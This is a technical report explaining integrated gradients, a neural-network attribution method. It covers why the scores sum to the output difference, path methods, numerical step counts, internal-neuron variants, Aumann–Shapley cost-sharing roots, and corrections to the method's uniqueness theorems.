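# Integrated gradients and the completeness axiom: why attributions sum to the output difference, and how that affects testing them

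## How integrated gradients works and why its scores add up

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a neural network's output among its inputs. It gives each pixel in an image, or each word in a sentence, a number that is positive if that input pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method to machine learning in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Economists already knew the mathematics as the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974, which splits a shared cost among the parties whose demands created it. The numbers from integrated gradients sum to the network's output at the actual input minus its output at a reference input that the user picks, a property called *completeness*.

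Integrated gradients addresses a question that a user might ask about a prediction: which features mattered, and by how much? Sarpong and Commey (2026) pose it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for answering it. A *feature* is whatever receives a score, which may be a pixel or a word or, later in this report, a neuron, a connection or a weight. A feature's *attribution* is the score that a method gives it for one output. The network is a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns one number, such as the score for the label "dog". If a network has a thousand labels, the user picks one and explains its score.

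A pixel's contribution can only be measured against a comparison point, called the *baseline* and written $x'$. For images it is often a black picture, and for text it is often a row of zeros in place of the vectors that stand for words. Sarpong and Commey also list the average of the data, a random training example, and a blurred copy of the input. The method divides up the *output difference*, $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and gives a network output close to zero, so that the output difference is nearly equal to $F(x)$.

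Two obvious ways to score features predate integrated gradients. The first, ablation, replaces a single feature with its baseline value, leaves the rest alone, and runs the network again. The resulting change in output is the feature's *ablation effect*. This takes one run per feature, or 10,000 runs for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. The second uses the gradient, the list of slopes $\partial F/\partial x_i$ that describe how fast the output would change if each feature moved a little. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. In a linear model, where $F$ is a weighted sum of the features, slope times feature value is exactly what the feature adds to the sum, so it seems natural to use the same product to score features in a network.

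### Why the slope at the input is not enough

However, a slope describes a function only near one point. Sundararajan and colleagues show why this matters with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises with slope 1 until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ could have caused the rise. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the rise to $x$.

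Using the slope at the baseline instead does not help. The slope there is 1, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 2, which is twice the actual change in output. The slope at either endpoint is not enough to calculate the change, because the output rises between them. Integrated gradients therefore averages the slope along the whole path. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the output difference.

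Integrated gradients does this with every feature at once. Start at the baseline and move to the input in a straight line, with all features moving together. The position after a fraction $\alpha$ of the trip is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

A feature's attribution is its change from the baseline value, times the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line. A feature that equals its baseline value therefore gets zero, even if the network's output depends on it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that, with a black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird can't receive any credit for the label "blackbird".

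### The proof

Completeness follows in three steps. Let

$$g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

be the network's output after a fraction $\alpha$ of the trip. This is a function of one variable, however many features the network has. At the start $g(0) = F(x')$ and at the end $g(1) = F(x)$.

Now ask how fast $g$ changes. As $\alpha$ grows, feature $i$ moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. By the chain rule, each feature adds its rate of movement times the slope of $F$ in its direction:

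$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is the output difference. On the right, the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and each term is one feature's attribution. So

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

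The argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so the identity holds for a trained network, for one with random weights, and for one that mislabels every picture. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about axioms in general, calling such a claim a theorem about the method rather than a hypothesis about a particular dataset or architecture.

For the proof, Sundararajan and colleagues require that $F$ be continuous everywhere and that the points where its slopes jump have measure zero, meaning that they fill no volume. Without continuity, the scores may not sum to the output difference. Suppose a function of one variable is 0 up to the midpoint of the path and 1 after it. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the integral is zero even though the output changes by 1.

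Kinks, such as those that ReLU creates, are usually harmless. If the path crosses a finite number of them, one can split it at the kinks, apply the fundamental theorem to each piece and add the results. The saturating example above has one such kink, halfway along. But a path can also run along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The kink is the line $x_1 = x_2$, which has no area in the plane, so the function meets the condition of the 2017 paper. Yet the whole path lies on that line, where the slopes do not exist, so the attributions are undefined.

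Software still returns numbers here because it assigns ReLU a slope at zero, usually 0. If the maximum is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, the program reports 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. If it is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$, the two scores are swapped. Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU with slope 1/2 at that point, gives 1/2 to each. The total is 1 in every version, so checking it would not reveal the problem. Real inputs seldom produce exact ties along a whole path, so this is more a flaw in the statement of the theorem than a practical problem.

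### A product of two features, and other paths

The smallest interesting case is $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. It works like a logical "and": the output is 1 only if both features are on. All of it is *interaction*, the part of an output that depends on several features together and belongs to none of them alone. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which on the straight line equals $\alpha$. Hence

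$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac12,$$

and by the same calculation $\mathrm{IG}_2 = \tfrac12$. The two halves sum to 1, the output difference. (The ablation effects are 1 and 1, since removing either feature kills the product.)

The straight line is a choice, and the proof never used its straightness. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any continuous, piecewise smooth route from baseline to input. A *path method* gives feature $i$ the attribution

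$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha ,$$

which is the slope times the speed of that feature, accumulated along the route. The chain rule again turns the sum over features into the derivative of $F(\gamma(\alpha))$, and its integral is again the output difference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn note that this covers even routes on which a feature doubles back.

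So every path method gives the right total, but the shares depend on the path. For the product $x_1x_2$, if $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 first, its attribution is 0, because the slope with respect to $x_1$ is 0 while $x_2$ is 0. The whole output is then attributed to $x_2$, which moves while $x_1$ is 1. In the reverse order, the whole output is attributed to $x_1$. Along the curve $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, where $x_2$ lags behind $x_1$, the shares are 1/3 for $x_1$ and 2/3 for $x_2$.

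Attributions can stop summing to the output difference if some parts of the path count more than others. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) covers methods that multiply the slope at each point by a weight $g(\alpha)$ before integrating. The attributions then sum to the integral of $g(\alpha)$ times the rate of change of the output, which generally differs from the output difference. In the product example, a weight of $2\alpha$, which favours points near the input, gives each feature 2/3, for a total of 4/3. According to the paper, the total is preserved if and only if the weight equals 1 wherever the output is changing. This condition is slightly too strict because errors can cancel. For a linear function, any weights that average 1 preserve the total.

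Sundararajan and colleagues wanted more from an attribution method than a correct total, and three other requirements recur throughout the literature.

- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output on every input receive the same attributions, however differently they compute it.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ too, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. (A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature on which the function does not depend.)
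- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.

Integrated gradients satisfies all of these axioms wherever its integrals exist. It uses only the slopes of $F$, which do not depend on how $F$ is programmed, and both differentiation and integration preserve weighted sums. Sensitivity follows from completeness, though less generally than the 2017 paper claims. The paper argues that if only one feature changed, its attribution must equal the entire output difference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn add that this requires a path along which no feature reverses direction.

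For example, let $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$ and take a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ that raises $x_2$ to 1, then raises $x_1$ to 1, then returns $x_2$ to 0. The output stays at 0 until the last step, when it rises to 1. $x_2$ therefore receives the full attribution of 1 and $x_1$ receives 0, even though $x_2$ has the same value at both ends of the path. Several uniqueness theorems, some since corrected, use axioms of this kind to single out path methods or the straight-line path.

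### What the computer adds up

For most networks nobody can solve the integral on paper. A program evaluates the slopes at a number of points on the line and averages them. The rule in the 2017 paper uses $m$ equal steps and takes the slope at the far end of each:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac1m \sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For $x_1 x_2$ with four steps, the slopes are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each feature gets their mean, 0.625, instead of the exact value of 0.5, so the total is 1.25 instead of 1. The excess of 0.25 is the *completeness gap*, the amount by which the sum of the computed attributions misses the output difference. For this function, the gap with $m$ steps is exactly $1/m$.

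| Steps | Attribution of each feature | Total | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The one-step row shows an older method, which multiplies each feature's change by the slope at the input.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, prove that the completeness gap comes entirely from this averaging. The argument repeats the completeness proof with a finite sum in place of the integral. We add the approximate attributions over all features and swap the order of the two sums. At each point on the line, the slopes times the distances add up, by the chain rule, to $g'(k/m)$, the rate of change of the output. The total is therefore the average of $g'$ over the $m$ points. The exact integral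 of $g'$ is the output difference, so the gap is the size of the numerical error from replacing that integral with the average.

The completeness gap checks only the total, though. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the exact attributions are 1 and −1 and the output difference is 0. Four steps give 1.25 and −1.25, which are both 25% too large in magnitude, yet the gap is zero. A large gap proves that some attributions are numerically wrong, but individual attributions can also be wrong when the gap is small. Comparing the attributions at $m$ and $2m$ steps is a better check, though the two runs together take three times as much computation as the first alone.

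Where the program places the points matters as much as their number. If it takes the slope in the middle of each step instead of at the end, the product example is exact with a single step. This is the one-point case of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which places and weights $m$ points so that they integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ without error. Feng and colleagues designed PolyGIN around this rule. It is a graph neural network, which works on nodes and links such as atoms and bonds, and it uses only sums, linear maps and squares, so its output is a polynomial in its inputs. Each block at most doubles the degree, so after four blocks the output has degree at most 16 and the slope along the path has degree at most 15. Eight points are therefore enough, and with eight points the measured gap fell to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

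PolyGIN lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on four of five datasets and was slightly more accurate on the fifth. The guarantee does not cover networks with ReLU or outputs that have passed through a softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, so it excludes nearly all models in common use. Exactness also made little difference to the explanations. When Feng and colleagues deleted the top-scoring nodes and observed how the prediction changed, ordinary integrated gradients with 50 points did almost as well on the same PolyGIN models.

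Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough for ordinary networks to bring the total within 5% of the output difference, and they used 100 to 1,000 for an especially non-linear translation network. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer steps in *GNN-VIEW*, a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models. Their weather model takes in about 4.8 million numbers, and their baseline is the long-term average of every field. For the 50 predictions on which the model erred most, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the output difference. In their case study of Hurricane Laura in 2020, four steps recovered 99.42% for a temperature forecast and 98.8% for a rainfall forecast, and 64 steps recovered 99.99%.

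Those are good figures for four evaluations, but the gap at four steps varied a good deal between predictions and at times exceeded the 5% limit from the 2017 paper. Lucatelli and colleagues keep four as the default for speed and advise eight for anyone running the tool on their own graphics processor. They also compared the attributions at $m$ and $2m$ steps, which guards against the kind of cancellation described above, and found them well correlated from four steps on. In the hurricane case, the rankings of inputs at four and 64 steps differed only in the order of one pair.

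Using too few steps can change a study's result substantially. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies the method to an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model in fine-tuning, and scales the adapter's contributions up and down. Its main measure is a difference in how similar certain attributions are to one another. That difference was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, and 0.31 with four. It then settled slowly, reaching 0.26 at the seven steps used in the main analysis. Stopping at three steps would have made the reported effect well under half as large.

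### Inside the network

The attributions discussed so far are for inputs. Much current work is on attributing the output to the model's internal components. Integrated gradients has several versions for this that go by the same name, but not all of them give scores that sum to the output difference.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed *conductance*. Keep the straight line from baseline to input, and count only the part of the slope that passes through a given neuron $y$:

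$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to an input is the sum of these pieces over all the neurons of a layer. Adding the conductances of one hidden layer therefore gives the integrated gradients of the inputs, and so the output difference. Adding the conductances of two layers would count the output difference twice. Every signal must also pass through the chosen layer. Many modern networks have connections that skip a layer, and that layer's sum leaves out whatever those connections carry.

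Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) point out in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance is a path method. As the input moves in a straight line, the hidden layer's neurons trace out a curve, and conductance is the path integral along that curve. It can therefore be computed efficiently by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to the neuron by the neuron's change at each step, then adding up the products. The curve can double back, since a neuron's activation may rise and then fall as the image brightens, which is why Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn argue that non-monotone paths are useful.

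Later researchers changed this calculation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the variants and warn that they are not guaranteed to satisfy the original axioms. One variant, IG-inputs, moves the input along the line, like conductance, but averages the slope over the whole line and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. The result equals conductance if the neuron changes at a steady rate and differs otherwise. Another, IG-activations, keeps the input fixed and moves the neuron's own value from its baseline to its actual value, as though the neuron were an input.

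Suppose a toy network has one input $x$, a hidden layer with two units, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, and an output equal to their product. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output difference is 1.

| Version | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs: average slope times total change | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-activations, both units together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

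The conductances are the shares from the curve $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ above, because the hidden units trace that curve. IG-inputs falls short because $h_2$ changes most late in the path, when its slope is high, and a plain average doesn't give those late changes more weight. The third row is 2 for a different reason. When a single unit moves and everything else is held fixed, the fundamental theorem applies to that unit alone, and its score equals the exact effect of replacing it with its baseline value. The scores are then ablation effects, which need not sum to any particular value. If all the units of a layer move together, the total is the effect of replacing the whole layer, which matches the output difference only if nothing bypasses that layer.

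*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) still uses the version in the second row as a comparison for a newer method. Its formula for integrated gradients multiplies a component's total change by its slope averaged over interpolated inputs. Using this formula may do little harm when ranking components, but a study that does so cannot apply the completeness theorem to its scores.

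Scoring connections between units takes even more care. *SCALAR* (2025) scores the links between the units of two sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a longer list of mostly silent units. It treats each downstream unit's activity as the function $F$ and the upstream units as the features, with a baseline of zero and five integration steps. By the theorem, the attributions sum to $F$ at the input minus $F$ at zero. *SCALAR* describes them as summing to $F$ at the input, which is correct only if the downstream unit is silent when all the upstream ones are. It then takes the root mean square over 576 samples to get one score per link, which discards the signs, so the scores no longer add up to a difference in $F$. In *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a model of the fruit fly's visual system, the scores for connections came substantially closer to the measured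 effects when the integration path matched the replacement made in the ablations.

Integrated gradients can also be applied to a model's weights. The input stays fixed while the weights move in a straight line from a baseline setting to their trained values. The same proof shows that the attributions of all the weights sum to the output with the trained weights minus the output with the baseline weights. Two weights in successive layers multiply each other, so a chain of two linear units with weights going from 0 to 1 is equivalent to the $x_1 x_2$ example, and each weight gets half the credit. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious baseline is the model before fine-tuning. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) uses integrated gradients in a similar way to estimate which parameters matter while a large model is being fine-tuned, because, as in the saturating example, the slope at a single moment can vanish even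 though the parameter matters.

Simplifying the formula removes the guarantee of completeness. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) scores individual weights along a path that changes several internal activations at once. For each connection, it uses a fixed number, the difference between the source unit's activity on the actual input and on a contrasting one, whereas the exact formula would follow that activity as it changes along the path. The paper therefore does not assume completeness for its scores. It then ranks the weights by absolute value, so two connections with opposite effects can appear together at the top of the list.

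## The case for requiring attributions to sum to the output difference

Completeness matters most when people use a network's output as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from a customer's credit record. Suppose such a model quotes 900 dollars a year, against 600 for a baseline customer. The customer may want to know why they pay 300 dollars more, and complete attributions account for the full amount: 250 for late payments, 120 for high debt, and −70 for a long credit history. If the attributions summed to 200, a third of the increase would be unexplained. When a network only picks the top label for a photograph, the exact number matters less, and a good ranking of the pixels may be enough.

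Completeness also puts the scores in the same unit as the output, because they must sum to the output difference. A ranking of features doesn't show whether a feature contributed 250 dollars or 500, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign: the size is how much of the change the feature contributed, and the sign is the direction.

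Scores in a common unit can be added over groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that uses atoms and pairs of atoms as features to predict whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, the pairs joined by a bond contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%. If the baseline output is near zero, as the paper recommends, the single atoms must account for the remaining 57%.

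Completeness also implies sensitivity on any path where no feature reverses direction, and it rules out the zero attribution that the plain gradient gave on the saturating function.

Sundararajan and colleagues also relied on axioms because they distrusted the available experiments. One experiment alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls. But the output might fall because the network never saw pictures damaged this way in training. They could think of no test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or in the attribution method. They argued that axioms rule out faults in the method, but this holds only for the faults that the axioms cover. For example, a path method that moves $x_1$ first and attributes all of $x_1x_2$ to $x_2$ still satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

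### Sharing a cost

Economists call a rule for splitting a joint cost *efficient* if the shares sum to the total. The best-known efficient rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. The parties join one at a time, and each pays the cost it adds. A party's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders. The payments in any one order sum to the total cost, so the averages do too. The Shapley value is the only rule that combines efficiency with symmetry, additivity and the dummy axiom.

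For a network, the parties are features, and joining means switching from the baseline value to the input value. Each order is a path from baseline to input that moves one feature at a time, and the Shapley value averages the attributions from these paths. It can differ sharply from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Whichever feature moves second raises the output from 0 to 1, so the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so it attributes the whole change to $x_1$. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

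The Aumann–Shapley rule comes from applying the Shapley value to small units instead of whole parties. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) treats every unit of every good as a separate player. In the example, the first good has one unit and the second has three. The single unit of the first good adds 1 to the output unless it arrives before all the others, so it gets 3/4. If we cut every unit in half, the first good's share rises to 0.82. With very small units, a random order brings in the two goods at an almost steady ratio of one to three, so it nearly follows the straight line that integrated gradients uses. The first good is then nearly always the scarce one, and its share approaches 1, the same share that integrated gradients gives it.

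The straight line also takes much less computation. The pixels of a 10,000-pixel picture can be switched on in 10,000! different orders, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs. The orders also pass through pictures in which some pixels are switched on and others are still black, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009), Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied the theory in 1978, to set telephone rates that shared the cost of service among users. Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal telephone bills. In *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982), Billera and Heath then proved that exactly one procedure has all four properties they considered desirable.

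Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, worked out what the adding-up requirement contributes. They start from four axioms that do not mention the total:

- Rescaling: measuring a good in tons instead of kilograms does not change what it really costs.
- Consistency: goods with the same effect on cost, such as red cars and blue cars, have the same price.
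- Additivity: if the cost is labour plus materials, the price is the sum of a price for labour and a price for materials.
- Positivity: if producing more never lowers the cost, no price is negative.

These axioms already force the straight line, but they don't say how to weight the points on it. If the producer makes the quantities $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ at a cost $F(a)$, the price of one unit of good $i$ must have the form

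$$P_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(ta)}{\partial x_i}\, d\mu(t),$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed set of non-negative weights. Putting all the weight at $t = 1$ gives marginal cost prices. Multiplied by the quantities, these are the older method of slope times feature value. Equal weights give the Aumann–Shapley prices, and so integrated gradients.

Now add the requirement that the prices, times the quantities, recover the whole cost. It is enough to look at a single good with $a = 1$ and a cost $f$ that starts at zero. The requirement becomes

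$$\int_0^1 f'(t)\, d\mu(t) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\, dt .$$

This must hold for every smooth cost function, so $f'$ can be any continuous function. Let $f'$ be a narrow bump around some point. For the equation to hold, the weight near that point must equal the weight a uniform average would give it. This is true at every point, so the weights are uniform. Within this family, completeness therefore distinguishes integrated gradients from slope times feature value. On the saturating function, a producer who charged marginal cost would recover none of the total cost.

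Samet and Tauman also prove a uniqueness theorem for marginal cost. They strengthen the positivity axiom so that a price can't be negative if the cost is non-decreasing near the quantity produced, even if it decreases elsewhere. Only marginal cost prices, up to a constant factor, then satisfy the four axioms. Someone who wants to know the effect of a small change from the present input has good reason to prefer the stronger axiom, but anyone who must account for the whole cost has to reject it.

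These theorems assume smooth cost functions, but networks with ReLU have kinks. *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) extends the rule to piecewise linear costs that never decrease, and proves that it is again the only rule satisfying five axioms of this kind. The extended rule takes the slopes a tiny random step away from the straight line and averages over the random steps. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1,1)$, where integrated gradients is undefined, half of the steps land on each side of the kink, so each feature gets 1/2. The theorem covers only some networks, because network outputs can decrease.

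### The uniqueness claims of 2017 and their correction

The 2017 paper makes two uniqueness claims, both of which are false as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing a theorem Eric Friedman published in 2004. The second is that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. An attribution method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal scores whenever swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

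The first claim can easily be corrected to include averages of path methods, which also satisfy the four axioms. The Shapley value is one such average. Lundstrom and colleagues found a deeper problem in 2022. Friedman's theorem is about costs, which never fall when someone orders more, so it covers only non-decreasing functions and non-negative shares. A network's output can fall as a pixel brightens, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this allows methods that Friedman's setting excludes.

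Their counterexample is $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The path from the earlier sensitivity example raises $x_2$, then raises $x_1$, then returns $x_2$ to 0. This gives attributions of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, which sum to the output difference of 0. The method satisfies all four axioms. But paths on which each feature moves in only one direction, and averages of such paths, can't give a negative attribution here, because $F$ never decreases as either feature grows.

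Paths with loops are worse. Suppose the input is $(1,1)$ and the path goes clockwise around the square $n$ times before taking the straight line. The scores are then $0.5 + n$ and $0.5 - n$. A thousand loops give scores of 1000.5 and −999.5, which still sum to 1.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that no attribution is negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, whose paths never reverse direction in any feature. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, like a cost function, which is possible because the slopes of a smooth $F$ are bounded. It then applies Friedman's theorem to the sum and uses linearity to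 subtract the linear part. The 2022 paper extends the result to ReLU networks, provided that the paths do not run along kinks. It leaves open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of path methods, if paths may reverse direction or loop.

The second claim fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when the two features have equal values. Lerma and Lucas pointed this out in 2021, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example path for features between 0 and 1. At time $t$, a feature moving a total distance $d$ has covered the fraction $t^{d^2}$ of it. Features with equal distances move together, as symmetry requires, but others do not. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, \tfrac12)$, this path gives 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each.

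### Axioms that do single out the straight line

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, and published the final version of their paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

| Methods considered | Axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
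| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All attribution methods | Division of monomials by exponent, continuity of Taylor approximations |

Affine scale invariance is like the economists' rescaling axiom. Attributions should not change if a temperature input switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match. This requirement forces the path to keep the same shape for every input, which excludes the example above. Proportionality says that if a function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value, just as investors in a common fund share the return in proportion to the money they put in.

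The last row starts from products of powers, such as $x_1^{100}x_2$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,2)$, the output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value splits this equally between the two variables, while integrated gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents, giving 100/101 to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$. If a method splits every such product in proportion to the exponents, and its scores for a smooth function are the limit of its scores for the function's Taylor polynomials, it must be integrated gradients.

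The proof for the third row shows how completeness helps determine the individual scores. *Symmetric monotonicity* compares scores per unit of movement. If the slope of $F$ with respect to one feature is never greater than the slope of $G$ with respect to another, then the first feature's score per unit in $F$ can't exceed the second's in $G$. (A feature that does not move must get zero.) Equal slopes therefore give equal scores per unit.

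For example, when $F = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. The function $G = x_2^2/2$ has the same slope with respect to $x_2$, so $x_1$ in $F$ must get the same score as $x_2$ in $G$. Since $G$ depends only on $x_2$, $x_1$ gets nothing in $G$ by the dummy axiom, and $x_2$ gets the whole output difference, 1/2, by completeness. Therefore $x_1$ gets 1/2 in $F$, and by completeness $x_2$ gets the other 1/2.

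The full proof repeats this step for longer products, moving one power at a time from one variable to another until only one variable is left. Linearity extends the result to all polynomials. For any other smooth function, there are polynomials whose slopes lie just below and just above its own, and monotonicity means its score must lie between theirs. Extending the result to ReLU networks requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or using a version of monotonicity that does not require slopes to exist everywhere.

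Anyone who accepts all the axioms in one of these sets has to use integrated gradients, so the dispute is about whether to accept the axioms. The theorems don't show that the axioms fit a particular use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks. They think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, and suggest treating the less common axioms as signs of where integrated gradients is preferable. The theorems also take the baseline as given and don't help in choosing it.

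### A defence for hidden layers

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post from an AI safety organisation, defends integrated gradients as a "decent" attribution method for use inside a network. The method is meant to measure how strongly the features of one layer influence those of the next, so that researchers can find groups of features that work together. The post adopts the four axioms of the 2017 paper and adds a fifth about coordinates.

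A hidden layer's activity is a vector, a list of numbers that changes if one rotates the axes. Suppose one rotates them until the vector, measured from the baseline, lies along the first axis. All the other coordinates are then zero, and the fifth axiom requires that they get no credit. Integrated gradients satisfies this because its straight path stays on the first axis. A bent path would, for some functions, give credit to a coordinate that is zero at both ends. The post's proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem and assumes that no path can produce a negative score for the function in question, so it also needs non-decreasing positivity.

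In the discussion below the post, a sceptic questioned whether completeness is needed at all. One commenter replied, without much confidence, that it normalizes the scores, and that numbers without any bound hardly deserve to be called attributions. This is only half right, because completeness fixes the overall scale, except when the output difference is zero, but does not bound the individual scores, as the looping paths show. Individual scores are bounded when no feature reverses direction along the path, because a feature's score then can't exceed the distance it moves times the steepest slope along the way.

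Apollo Research has no principled way to choose a baseline for hidden layers. Using each layer's average activity would break completeness, because a layer's average can differ from the value computed from the previous layer's average. For example, if a unit is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average is 0 and the square of that average is 0, but the average of its square is 1. The scores for the inputs to a unit in the next layer would then not sum to that unit's difference from its own average.

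The fifth axiom also makes the result for a single input somewhat trivial, because the direction that matters is always the activity vector itself. Apollo Research therefore combines the scores from many inputs by taking their root mean square, so that positive and negative scores do not cancel. It accepts that the result no longer satisfies completeness.

### Scores that sum to a correlation

It is possible to combine many inputs and keep a meaningful total. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, wanted to know which brain areas a model relies on across a whole dataset, and wanted to get the score of an area by adding up the scores of its parts. They chose the correlation between the model's predictions $f(x)$ and the true values $y$ as the total to divide:

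$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \mu_f)(y - \mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. By completeness, one can replace $f(x)$ with the sum of its attributions $g_j(x)$ plus the average output at the baselines. That average and $\mu_f$ are constants. They multiply $y - \mu_y$, which averages to zero, so they drop out. What remains is

$$\rho = \sum_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[g_j(x)\,(y - \mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y},$$

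and each term is the score of one feature. A feature scores highly if its attributions tend to be high when the true value is high. The derivation works for any method that satisfies completeness. Lelièvre and Chen also tried a version of the Shapley value, saw no significant difference, and recommend integrated gradients because it is cheaper. The method suits only data in which a feature means the same thing in every example. A point in a standardized brain scan does, but a pixel in a collection of cat photographs does not.

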